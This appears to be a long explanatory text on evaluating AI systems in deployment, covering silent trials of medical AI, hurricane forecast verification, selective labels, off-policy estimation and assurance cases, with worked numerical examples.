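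Real comparisons often end without a clear winner. In Stockholm, the best AI tool caught 17 bleeds that the first radiologist missed, and the radiologist caught 10 that the tool missed. The p-value is 0.12 on the one-sided test that Järlevi and colleagues used and about 0.25 on the two-sided test above. In Berlin, the radiologists' reports included 33 bleeds that the software missed, and the software flagged 29 that were not in the reports. Adding those 29 to the 238 in the reports would have raised the number found by 12%. A model that is no better than the radiologists can therefore still be worth using alongside them, provided that they act on its correct flags.

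The group should run the same test on scans without an urgent finding. Otherwise a model could come out ahead by marking every scan as urgent. Among the Berlin scans without a bleed, only the software raised a false alarm in 88 cases and only the radiologists did in 10, so the radiologists were clearly better at ruling out a bleed.

### A trial that exposed a broken model

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that did what that test guards against. Doctors at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children wanted to predict from ultrasound images which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need surgery. The model's developers hoped it would spare some children invasive tests. They trained it on 1,643 kidney records from 294 patients. On a random fifth of that data, it had an area under the curve of 0.90, a sensitivity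 of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. The clinical team treated patients as usual without seeing the model's predictions, while a separate research team ran the model on images from each visit and later recorded who had surgery. On 523 new kidney records, the area under the curve fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity was zero because the model marked every kidney as needing surgery.

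The researchers considered three possible causes of the failure: the patients' age, the side of the obstructed kidney, and the image file format. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither explained the failure. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the area only to 0.51, and blanking out one or the other raised it to 0.57 at most. The training images were JPEGs, a format that discards fine detail, and the trial images were PNGs, which keep it. When the researchers saved the trial images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the area rose to 0.85.

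They had used the trial data to make the repair, so it could no longer serve as an independent test. They retrained the model on the combined old and new data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidney records. The area under the curve was 0.91, with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. A test on archived images could not have revealed the fault, because the archive had the same format as the training data.

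The evidence for the repaired model has limits. The ground truth was whether surgeons operated, which depends on their judgement and families' wishes. The researchers also treated repeated scans of a child as independent, and the 75 obstructed records in the second trial came from only 28 patients. They reported a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup they checked and took this as support for the model's safety. But the 100% sensitivity for girls came from only six obstructed records. Even if those records were independent, the failure-free bound would allow a miss rate of up to 39%.

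### Read the faults in the log

The Toronto fault would have been visible on the first day, before anyone knew which children would need surgery, because the model marked every kidney. The group can also see signs of several other faults without ground truth.

A broken feed appears as a gap between the number of scans taken and the number of results returned. The invented group takes about 137 scans a day, so a morning with no results should stand out. At Michigan, the model failed to run on 10 of 356 days, after a fault in the feed that reports admissions and transfers. When Ötles and colleagues recomputed the scores from complete records, 46 patients' scores changed drastically, and 41 of those patients had been in hospital for many of the days when the model failed to run.

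Missing inputs are harder to notice, because the model still gives an answer. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, silently ran 12 models at Stanford that predict the results of laboratory tests. All 12 ranked cases less well than they had in tests on stored data, and the area under the curve fell by 0.01 to 0.08. The models did better when more of their inputs were available, and the researchers suspected that some data in the research database was not accessible when the models made their predictions. The group can check for this by logging which inputs arrive for each case.

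A changed population shows up as a drift in the patients' ages, the mix of scanners or the distribution of scores. A faulty connection can produce the same drift, and Ötles and colleagues devised a way to tell them apart. After the trial, they extracted the trial year's data a second time, from the research database, and ran the model on it again. Any difference between the previous year and this second extract comes from changes in patients and care. Any difference between the second extract and the live run comes from the data connection. For the area under the curve, the sum was

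0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016

The patients had become slightly easier to rank, so the live connection accounted for more than the whole decline in ranking performance. That decline was only 0.011 and could have been due to chance. The predicted risks themselves also became less accurate, but most of that deterioration came from the change of year. The researchers then replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the stored version. In the first half of the trial, replacing only the medication histories raised the area under the curve from 0.769 to 0.787, so the researchers knew where to start repairs.

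Alarm volume is the easiest thing to count. In the London mammography trial, the daily totals alone would have revealed the excess recalls.

Timing matters as much as volume when a system sorts a queue. A correct mark that comes after the radiologist has opened the scan is no use for sorting. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends that researchers report how often a model's first alarm comes before staff recognise the problem, and by how long.

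Silent running can also reveal faults outside medicine. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested upgrades to the skills of a simulated robot arm. Running each new version in shadow mode revealed 40% of the upgrade faults that isolated tests had missed. The figure may not carry over to real machines, because the robot and its surroundings were simulated.

### What published trials measure and leave out

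*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, the review mentioned earlier, was led by researchers at Adelaide University and selected 75 trials from 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all of the trials reported technical measures, such as the area under the curve or the share of alarms that were correct. Far fewer reported checking the outputs against a ground truth established at the site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. This is a serious gap, because an accuracy figure is only as reliable as the ground truth used to calculate it. The trials also gave relatively little attention to how staff would use the system or what patients and other affected people thought of it.

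Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that no formal guidelines exist for running a silent trial. In it, Lana Tikhomirov, a co-author of the review, criticises some trials for using measures with no clinical value. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched more broadly for evidence on how medical AI performs after development and included only 18 studies. They found little direct evidence from live use, most of it from rich countries and much of it from radiology. In Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI*, Melissa McCradden, who worked at the Toronto hospital, calls its silent trials an "algorithm graveyard". Published results probably make the models look better than they are, since a team whose model fails in a silent trial has little reason to publish.

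McCradden leads CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance for silent trials. In their 2025 proposal, McCradden and colleagues argue that hospitals use these trials too rarely and too narrowly. Besides measuring accuracy, a hospital could use one to choose the threshold, check data security, test whether the model works equally well for different local patients, and involve those patients in the decision. The group prefers the name "translational trial" and wants the trials to also cover legal, economic and environmental matters. McCradden would like them to be mandatory.

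The wider programme addresses the review's complaints, but a silent trial can't cover all of it. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that hidden outputs can suggest how a system might save time but can't establish that it reduces workload. The Toronto researchers studied such matters separately. They timed the software, which gave an answer in under a minute, and surveyed 44 families, 68% of whom supported the use of AI in their care. A hospital group could similarly ask radiologists to read old scans with the model's marks displayed while the silent trial continues on new ones.

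### The cost, and the ethics of withholding output

Computing costs little compared with staff. Corbin and colleagues spent less than $300 on cloud services for their five-week trial of 12 models, but they also needed engineers, data scientists, specialists in the hospital's record system, and network and security staff. Reusable software such as *STEP* may save some of that work, although each hospital still has to build and check its own data connections. Experts also have to be paid to settle disagreements between the model and the radiologists. If these occurred as often as in Berlin, on 3.3% of scans, the invented group would have about 410 to settle in three months, which would take nearly 70 hours at ten minutes each.

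The ethical objection to silent running is that the group withholds information that could help its patients. In a year, the model marks 16 urgent findings that the radiologists miss. *Transforming sepsis management* raises the same problem for AI that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Silent running complicates informed consent. It also weakens equipoise, the real uncertainty about which option is better, which normally justifies a medical trial.

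One reply is that before the trial nobody knows whether the model's marks are useful. If doctors in Toronto had seen and trusted the first model, they would have treated every child as a candidate for surgery. Another reply is that patients receive the care they would have had anyway. Ethics committees have accepted this kind of reasoning for studies of stored scans. The Alfred Hospital's committee judged its study low-risk and waived consent, and the Berlin board also waived it. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* explains that a US review board may waive consent if a study meets five criteria, including minimal risk, no harm to patients' rights or welfare, and proof that the study would be impracticable without the waiver. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that silent trials in the United States typically qualify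 for a faster review, but the board must decide whether the system counts as a medical device, and it requires checks for bias across subgroups.

Both replies are convincing when nobody has checked the mark, but they fail once an expert has confirmed a bleed that the patient's doctor doesn't know about, because the finding is no longer uncertain. The group therefore needs its rule for contacting doctors, and the expert should read disagreements within hours. A weekly review would save money, but some patients would learn of an urgent finding too late.

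The replies also weaken as the results accumulate. The group can honestly say at 4 to 1 that it doesn't know whether the model finds more than its radiologists do, but it can't say so at 16 to 4. By then it would need another reason to keep hiding the marks, such as an unacceptable number of false alarms.

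## Work out what would have happened with the system in charge

While the silent trial runs, the radiologists' reports determine which patients see a surgeon, which have a second scan and which go home. What the hospital group later learns about those patients therefore reflects decisions made without the model, but the group wants to know what would happen if the model sorted the scans.

How well a parallel trial shows what would have happened with the system in charge depends on the task. A hurricane follows the same path whatever the forecast. But a biopsy can reveal a cancer only if a doctor orders it, and braking changes what a car's sensors record afterwards.

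### When the outcome arrives anyway

Weather forecasting comes close to an ideal parallel trial. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts where the centre of each active storm will be, up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff work out where each storm went and measure how far off every forecast was. They can score a computer model on the same storms at the same hours, because neither the Center's forecasts nor the model's affect where a storm goes.

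*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for 2025, the first season in which the center used AI-based models in its live forecasting. The table compares the average errors of the center's official forecasts and Google DeepMind's model, in nautical miles (1.85 km).

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
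|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the model's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days but slightly larger at five. In the eastern Pacific, the model's error was smaller from two days onwards, and 22% smaller at five days. On storm strength, the forecasters did about as well as the model in the Atlantic and better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

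Some seasons are easier to forecast than others, so the center also runs a simple baseline that uses only a storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. The baseline's three-day forecasts for the Atlantic were off by 293.5 nautical miles. The error was 72% smaller for the official forecasts and 77% smaller for DeepMind's model.

The model did even better the following year. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, the model's five-day track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30%, and the two were level on strength. In October, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida panhandle. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, three days ahead, the model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the conventional American and European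 systems were at least a day late.

These scores rest on fewer independent cases than forecasts. The 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts in the 2025 comparison came from at most 11 named storms, and successive forecasts for one storm tend to have similar errors. The 2026 Atlantic season had only ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* reports that forecasters began using the AI models as guidance during the 2025 season, so the trial was not silent. The official forecasts were therefore made with some help from the model. If that help was useful, the scores understate the model's lead over unaided forecasters.

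### When someone has to look for the outcome

*Selective labels* are outcomes known only for some cases because of earlier decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court may want to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial, but its records can show this only for defendants it released.

Training or testing a model on such records covers only the people whom judges chose to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) distinguishes P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of a new crime (Y) given what is in the file (X), from P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the same chance among people whom a judge released (D = 1). The court wants the first, but the records give the second. If judges notice warning signs in court that never reach the file, released defendants will be safer than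 detained ones with identical files. A model could then predict well for the released defendants and still be wrong about the detained ones.

In medicine, the same problem is called *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

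| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50/75 × 100 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5/40 × 400 = 50 |

Biopsies found 55 cancers, and the scan had flagged 50 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 91%. But the 40 people biopsied after a normal scan represent 400 people with normal scans. Scaling each row up to its full size gives 117 cancers, of which the scan flagged 67, so sensitivity falls to 57%. Specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

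The correction assumes that nothing except the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 because they could feel a lump, the other 360 probably had fewer cancers, and 57% is too low. Without any assumption about the people who had no biopsy, the data would allow a sensitivity anywhere from 12% to 94%.

The corrected figure also depends heavily on a few cases. If biopsies had found two cancers after a normal scan instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. After correction, the area under the curve was as uncertain as in a study of about 100 people who all had the test.

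The hospital group would have the same trouble if it re-read 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 scans that both the model and the radiologists called clear. A single miss in the sample would raise the estimated number of misses among all 12,000 from zero to 12.

Researchers sometimes use a different test for the cases that seem clear. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had angiography, the definitive test. The researchers checked the other 74 by watching for later signs of a clot, so a scan that missed a small clot would have counted as correct if the clot caused no trouble.

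In the screening example, the test under study influenced who had a biopsy. In a silent trial, existing practice influences who has a confirming test, and this can reverse the comparison. Over a year, the invented group's model catches 492 of 500 urgent findings and its radiologists catch 480. If patients had a confirming test only when a radiologist reported a finding, the group would know of only 480 findings. The radiologists would appear to have caught all 480 and the model 476, or 99.2%. The 16 findings that only the model caught would count as false alarms.

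Disagreements between people can supply some of the missing labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that a case left unlabeled under one decision-maker might have been labeled under another. If the group assigned scans to radiologists roughly at random, and one radiologist ordered confirming tests far more often than the others, that radiologist's test results would reveal some of what the others overlook. But if every radiologist overlooks a certain kind of finding, comparing them will not reveal it.

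*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes treating the experts' judgement as correct where they consistently agree. This may be reasonable for training a model, but it's unsuitable for testing whether the model is better than the experts, because it assumes they are right in the cases where nobody has checked.

Some outcomes remain unknown even after a system takes over. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses a model that accepts every case, such as a loan application, that scores above a threshold. The model's owner sees outcomes only for accepted cases, so a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. The hospital group would have a similar problem if it ordered confirming tests only for scans the model marked as urgent.

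### When existing practice changes the outcome

A recorded outcome can also mislead when the people in charge affected it by acting, because the record shows only what happened under the decision they took. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes these *intervention effects* from selective labels.

Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, faced this problem in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county helps some tenants facing eviction pay their rent, largely on a first-come, first-served basis. The researchers built a model to identify the 100 tenants most likely to use homelessness services within a year. On past data, about 20% of the tenants it selected used those services within a year, compared with about 2% of all tenants facing eviction.

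The model then ran in shadow mode. In September 2022 it produced a list of 100 people, while the county went on allocating aid as before. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. Twelve people on the list had received aid through the existing process, including four of the 22.

Eighteen people without aid used services, as did four of the twelve recipients. Vajiac and colleagues treat this total of 22 as a lower bound on how many people on the list would have used services if nobody had received aid, because if aid prevents homelessness, some of the other eight recipients might have needed services without it. The upper bound is 30, which assumes all eight would have used services.

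Choosing a figure between 22 and 30 requires knowing how well the aid works. In an earlier study in Chicago, people who asked for help when funds were available were 76% less likely to become homeless in the next six months than people who asked when funds had run out. If aid had been equally effective in Allegheny County, where four recipients used services, about 17 would have done so without it, but there were only twelve recipients. Four cases are too few to show that aid worked less well there, but the Chicago figure can't simply be applied to Allegheny County.

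Chance adds more uncertainty than the aid does. A result of 22 out of 100 is compatible with a long-run rate between about 14% and 31%. Shelter use is also only a proxy for homelessness, because people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas may never use a shelter.

The trial showed that the model would choose different people from the existing process. Seventeen of the 22 had neither asked for help nor received any. But on past data, the model identified only 4% of people who became homeless for the first time, compared with 55% of those who became homeless again. In one group of tenants the researchers examined, more than 80% of aid recipients had never been homeless. Putting the model in charge could therefore take aid away from many people whom the county now helps.

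The shadow trial also can't show how many of the 17 would have kept their homes if the county had paid their rent, because the people at highest risk may have problems that rent money doesn't solve. Vajiac and colleagues plan to test this with a randomised trial that would assign aid by chance within each list. Comparing the unaided people on the two lists would show which process picks those at higher risk. Comparing aided with unaided people on the same list would show what the aid achieves. Because the trial would deny money to some eligible applicants, the researchers are also considering a comparison with people who happened to call when funds had run out.

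Some decisions make it impossible to see what the alternative would have led to. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, in many cases because doctors withdrew or limited life support. If a developer records all these deaths as failures to recover, the model largely learns to predict when doctors will withdraw or limit treatment. Its pessimistic predictions could then encourage doctors to withdraw treatment, and the resulting deaths would seem to confirm the predictions.

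For each patient whose outcome was hidden, Shen and colleagues used three to five experts' estimates of the chance of recovery. These estimates are opinions, but they revealed differences between models that an approver looking only at the known outcomes would have missed. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for the patients with hidden outcomes.

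### When every action changes the next input

In a car's shadow mode, a person drives while the software uses live sensor data to compute what it would do. Engineers record its outputs and look for cases where they differ from the driver's actions.

The comparison holds only briefly. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the software would brake gently, at 3 m/s², but the driver doesn't brake. After two seconds, the real car is six metres ahead of where the software would have put it and travelling about 22 km/h faster. From then on, the software is responding to a situation it would have avoided.

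A parallel trial can hide errors that accumulate. For example, software with a slight steering error might make the car drift five centimetres to the right every second if it were in charge, putting the car a metre off course after 20 seconds. In the trial, a person is driving, so the car stays in its lane and the log shows only a small, steady disagreement.

Some parts of the software are easier to judge. If it predicts that a cyclist will turn left, the cyclist's later movements show whether the prediction was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite researchers who tested a monitor by comparing the predicted paths of other road users with their actual ones. The main exception is when a cyclist reacts to the car, because the cyclist might have moved differently with the system in charge.

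To judge the driving itself, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened if the software had been in control. In 2015, Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner proposed a method called *virtual assessment of automation in field operation*. A person drives the real car while the software drives a virtual copy through a simulation built from the real car's sensor data. Engineers can then see whether the virtual car hits anything.

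But everyone else on the road was reacting to the real car. If the virtual car brakes and the driver behind it repeats their recorded movements, the simulation may show a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Schwall and colleagues, who reconstructed the paths that automated cars would have taken on public roads and also modelled how other road users might have responded. The result then depends on how those responses are modelled as well as on the driving software, so errors in the simulator carry over into the evidence. Chatbots present a similar difficulty because a user's next message depends on the last answer. Replaying old conversations through a new language model only partly solves this.

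Reconstruction is also necessary when a safety system has already acted. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that checks each movement a self-driving car plans and either allows it or intervenes. When the monitor allows a movement and nothing else interferes, later sensor data show whether that was right. When it intervenes and the car stops safely, the stop looks the same whether the intervention averted a danger or there was none. Someone has to work out from the earlier data what would have happened if the monitor had allowed the movement.

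The distinction can be fine. In one entry of an invented log in their paper, the car is 23.1 metres from an object and closing at 7.5 metres per second. In the next, it is 22.4 metres away and closing at 7.3. In both cases the car would reach the object in about 3.1 seconds and the monitor intervenes, yet the reconstruction labels the first intervention necessary and the second a false alarm.

A few wrong labels can overwhelm the evidence when failures are rare, and Salako and Muhammad's analysis assumes the labels are correct. Their example has 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If 5,000 of those decisions were interventions, and the reconstruction mislabelled one in 1,000 of them, there would be five wrong labels and four recorded failures.

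### Reweight the decisions people did make

When existing practice sometimes does what the new system would do, its records can provide an estimate without a simulator. *Off-policy estimation* infers one decision rule's results from data gathered under another. The simplest version gives each past case a weight:

estimated average outcome = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · yᵢ

For case *i*, xᵢ is what the record shows about it, aᵢ is the action people took, and yᵢ is the outcome. μ is the probability that existing practice takes that action in such a case, and π is the probability that the new system would. If existing practice takes an action in a quarter of such cases and the new system would take it in half, each case with that action gets a weight of two. After weighting, each action appears as often as it would under the new system.

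Suppose the hospital group looks back at 1,000 patients. Radiologists read some of their scans at once and left the others in the queue. Under the new rule, radiologists would read scans at once only for patients on blood thinners.

| Patients | Read at once | Of these, harmed | Left in the queue | Of these, harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 on blood thinners | 320 | 32 | 80 | 16 |
| 600 others | 300 | 6 | 300 | 12 |

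Under existing practice, 66 patients (6.6%) came to harm. One tempting way to judge the new rule is to look only at the 620 patients whom the radiologists happened to treat as it would. Of these, 44 came to harm, or 7.1%, so the rule looks worse than existing practice. But patients on blood thinners, who are at greater risk, are over-represented among the 620. The radiologists followed the rule for 80% of them and for 50% of the others, so the weights are 1/0.8 and 1/0.5. The weighted total is

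32/0.8 + 12/0.5 = 40 + 24 = 64

The estimated rate is 6.4%, slightly better than existing practice. The difference of two patients in 1,000 could easily be chance, but correcting the mix has changed which option appears better.

The method works only if the record contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors asked for an immediate reading when a patient looked ill, but didn't record that reason, those patients were sicker than their files suggest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this problem for judges, who may see things that the algorithm can't. A single estimate requires assuming that, among people with the same file, whether an outcome was recorded is unrelated to what it would be. Without that assumption, the data may support only a range. Shen and colleagues doubt that such assumptions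 hold after cardiac arrest, because doctors withdraw treatment based on the same kind of judgement that the model is supposed to improve.

The method also needs overlap, meaning that current practice must sometimes include each action the new system would take. If the action occurs in one case in 100, that case gets a weight of 100, and a single unusual patient can determine the result. If it never occurs, μ is zero and there is no case to weight. For example, if the radiologists always read an unconscious patient's scan at once, past data cannot show what would happen if the model left such a scan in the queue.

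This is a serious limitation for studying rare failures, because many of the worst failures are actions that no competent person would take. Human drivers hardly ever brake hard on a motorway for an object that isn't there, so records of their driving contain almost nothing about how the driver behind would react.

Long sequences make the problem worse, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. If a driver and the software made ten decisions a second and agreed on each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, they would agree on all 100 decisions in only 0.6% of ten-second stretches of driving.

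Sorting scans is partly like weather forecasting and partly like driving. The model's marks don't change what is in a scan, but moving one scan forward delays others. The weighting formula leaves out these delays because it treats each patient separately. The group can calculate them by simulating the queue with the logged arrival times and the reading order the model would have chosen. If each scan takes six minutes to read, moving an urgent scan from eighth place to first saves that patient 42 minutes and delays the seven others by six minutes each. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read at the same speed and follow the model's order.

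### How people respond once they see the output

No silent trial can test that assumption, and the miss rate in service depends on it. In the group's year of data, the model catches 16 of the 20 urgent findings that the radiologists miss, and the radiologists catch four of the eight that the model misses. If the radiologists saw the model's marks, acted on every correct one and were never misled, they would miss only the four findings that both miss now. If they ignored the correct marks and the wrong ones led them to dismiss the four findings they now catch alone, they would miss 24. The same silent trial is therefore consistent with the miss rate falling from today's 4% to 0.8% or rising to 4.8%.

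Trials in which people see the system's output have had mixed results. In one randomised trial, oncologists who received predictions of which patients were likely to die had more conversations with patients about serious illness. In another, a system identified people with an irregular heartbeat who were at high risk of stroke, but their doctors did not start more of them on blood thinners. AI assistance in colonoscopy has helped doctors find more polyps, but not significantly more of the advanced growths that matter most.

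The hurricane forecasters could consult DeepMind's model for part of the 2025 season, but their three-day Atlantic forecasts were still less accurate than the model's own. Output from some of the AI models didn't always arrive in time, and forecasters were still learning how far to trust it. Lowry explains that the center also knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials planning an evacuation can't act on a prediction that jumps around every six hours. Average track error doesn't measure the benefit of that steadiness.

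If the group has its radiologists read old scans with the marks displayed, as suggested earlier, the model's mistakes will be hard to study at their natural frequency. The model misses 1.6% of urgent findings. To encounter 12 such misses, the number of wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment, the radiologists would have to read about 75,000 scans, 750 of them urgent, which is 18 months of the group's work. The group could add extra mistakes, as the mammogram experimenters did, but readers who meet many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

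## Argue from test results to performance in use

The silent trial covered only the hospital group's own sites. Suppose the group now plans to take over several smaller hospitals with older scanners and wants to know beforehand how well the model would sort their scans. Nobody has run the model there, so the group would have to argue from the supplier's test results to performance in the new hospitals.

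The argument depends on several conditions, any of which can fail. The test cases must represent the new setting, be independent of the training cases, be correctly labelled, and be numerous enough. The installed system must be the one the supplier tested, and the setting must stay as the argument describes it.

### A worked case: retinal scans

Picardi and Habli (2019), in *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, wrote out such an argument for a published system that interprets three-dimensional scans of the retina. One neural network maps the tissues in a scan, and a second uses the map to identify diseases and suggest one of four kinds of referral. The argument's central claim was that the second network does at least as well as human experts. They attached to this claim the information needed to judge it: the technology, the clinical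 setting, the training, validation and test data, the benchmark and the results.

The network was trained on 14,884 scans and tested on 997 others. Using the scans alone, the network matched the two best of eight experts and beat the other six. When the experts could also see clinical notes and retinal photographs, they improved, and the network matched five and beat three.

Setting this out exposed several gaps. All the data came from Moorfields Eye Hospital, so Picardi and Habli limit the claim to that hospital and note that no evidence shows it would hold elsewhere. The developers argued that doctors could inspect the tissue map to understand a recommendation, but it was unclear how well this worked for them, and the map doesn't explain how the second network gets from tissues to a referral. The evidence that the system works on different scanners came from two devices, one of which supplied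 only 116 test scans. The case also did not directly address patient safety, since a system can match the experts on average and still make more dangerous mistakes.

The York researchers later developed a fuller method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) first issued as guidance. The journal version by Paterson and colleagues has six stages. Engineers define the model's role and setting, make the safety requirements measurable, and then justify the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the assurance case.

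In the road-sign example, the engineers start from the number of stop signs a car could acceptably miss per 1,000 miles and derive what the detector must do in each video frame. It must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.

Moving between units like this is risky. If testers pooled the frames from 20 signs, a detector that never missed 19 of the signs and always missed the other would also score 95%. The car would drive past one stop sign in 20. The assurance case therefore has to show how many frames the detector missed and that those frames are spread across signs.

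### Do the test cases represent the setting?

Paterson and colleagues ask for data that are *relevant*, resembling what the system will meet, and *complete*, covering the conditions that matter. In their example, the images came from Germany but the car would drive in Britain, so the engineers had to remove images of signs that British roads don't have. For completeness, they list levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage. These give 1,728 combinations, although some could never occur. The data contained too little heavy rain, so they added synthetic images. Using these requires separate evidence that artificial rain affects the detector as real rain does.

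To predict an overall failure rate, testers also have to weight each kind of input by how common it is, using the formula given earlier:

p = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of inputs of kind *i*, and pᵢ is the system's failure rate on them. Suppose the supplier's tests gave the miss rates below for urgent scans, and the new hospitals have more blurred images and more scanners that are new to the model.

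| Kind of urgent scan | Miss rate | Share of test | Adds to test rate | Share in new hospitals | Adds to in-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 90% | 0.90% | 70% | 0.70% |
| Blurred | 5% | 9% | 0.45% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Unfamiliar scanner | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 15% | 3.00% |
| Total | | 100% | 1.55% | 100% | 4.45% |

The model would meet the group's 4% limit in the test but exceed it in the new hospitals. The silent trial would not have shown this problem, because its 1.6% miss rate agrees with the supplier's figure.

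The forecast of 4.45% is uncertain. If the supplier tested 1,000 urgent scans, only ten came from unfamiliar scanners, and the 20% miss rate is based on two misses among those ten. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 51%. Even if the other two rates were exact, the overall miss rate in the new hospitals could be from 2% to 9%.

The supplier would get the most precise forecast from the same number of scans by making the number of test cases of each kind proportional to wᵢ√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). This gives more cases to kinds that are common in service or have an uncertain outcome. For the new hospitals, that means about 430 ordinary scans, 200 blurred ones and 370 from unfamiliar scanners, which would reduce the standard error of the forecast from 1.9 percentage points to 0.5.

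A test set built this way no longer resembles the setting, so its raw score does not predict performance there. The same is true of the final test in AMLAS, where Paterson and colleagues want testers to over-represent difficult but realistic cases. If the test scans were split equally among the three kinds, the model would miss 8.7% of them, and testers would have to reweight the results to get back to 4.45%.

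Reweighting corrects the mix but assumes that the rate within each kind of scan stays the same in use. If the supplier's "unfamiliar" scanners were all of one make and the new hospitals use another, the 20% may not apply. The group can check the mix by counting the scans of each kind as they arrive. Checking the rates normally requires ground truth, though some methods try to estimate accuracy from unlabelled scans.

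### Are the cases independent, rightly labelled and numerous enough?

Developers can overfit to a test set without training on it, by using it to choose between versions. Suppose a supplier has 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 4% on urgent scans, and tests them all on the same 125 urgent scans. If their errors were independent, it is more likely than not that at least one version would miss no more than one scan, and so appear to meet the group's claim. Versions of the same model tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

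AMLAS therefore separates three sets of data. Developers build the model with the first and compare candidates on the second. They don't run the model on the third, the verification data, until they think the model is ready for release, and people outside the development team should collect and manage that set. The group can ask the supplier who held the verification data, how often anyone ran a model on it, and whether any patient appears in more than one set. If the verification data wasn't independent, the model's score will usually drop on new cases from the same hospitals, where a change of setting can't explain the drop.

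For labels, Paterson and colleagues suggest training the staff who draw boxes around signs and rechecking a random sample of their work. In a hospital, the evidence would include how often experts agreed and whether later tests confirmed their readings. If 2% of the test scans labelled urgent were actually clear, a perfect model would appear to miss 2%. Experts can find such errors by re-reading the scans the model appears to get wrong. Errors that the training and test labels share are harder to find, because the model can learn to repeat them.

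The test needs enough cases of each important kind of input, as the ten unfamiliar-scanner images show. A supplier who reports only the total number of cases may have almost no evidence about the kinds that will account for most failures.

### Is it the same system, and will the setting last?

The model that a supplier installs can differ from the one it tested. In the road-sign example, the engineers develop the detector with one software library, but the computer in the car needs a lighter version that stores the model's parameters less precisely. Paterson and colleagues therefore have them repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware. The hospital group could similarly send a few hundred of the supplier's test scans through its live connection and compare each score with the one the supplier recorded. A frozen model should give the same scores, apart from rounding.

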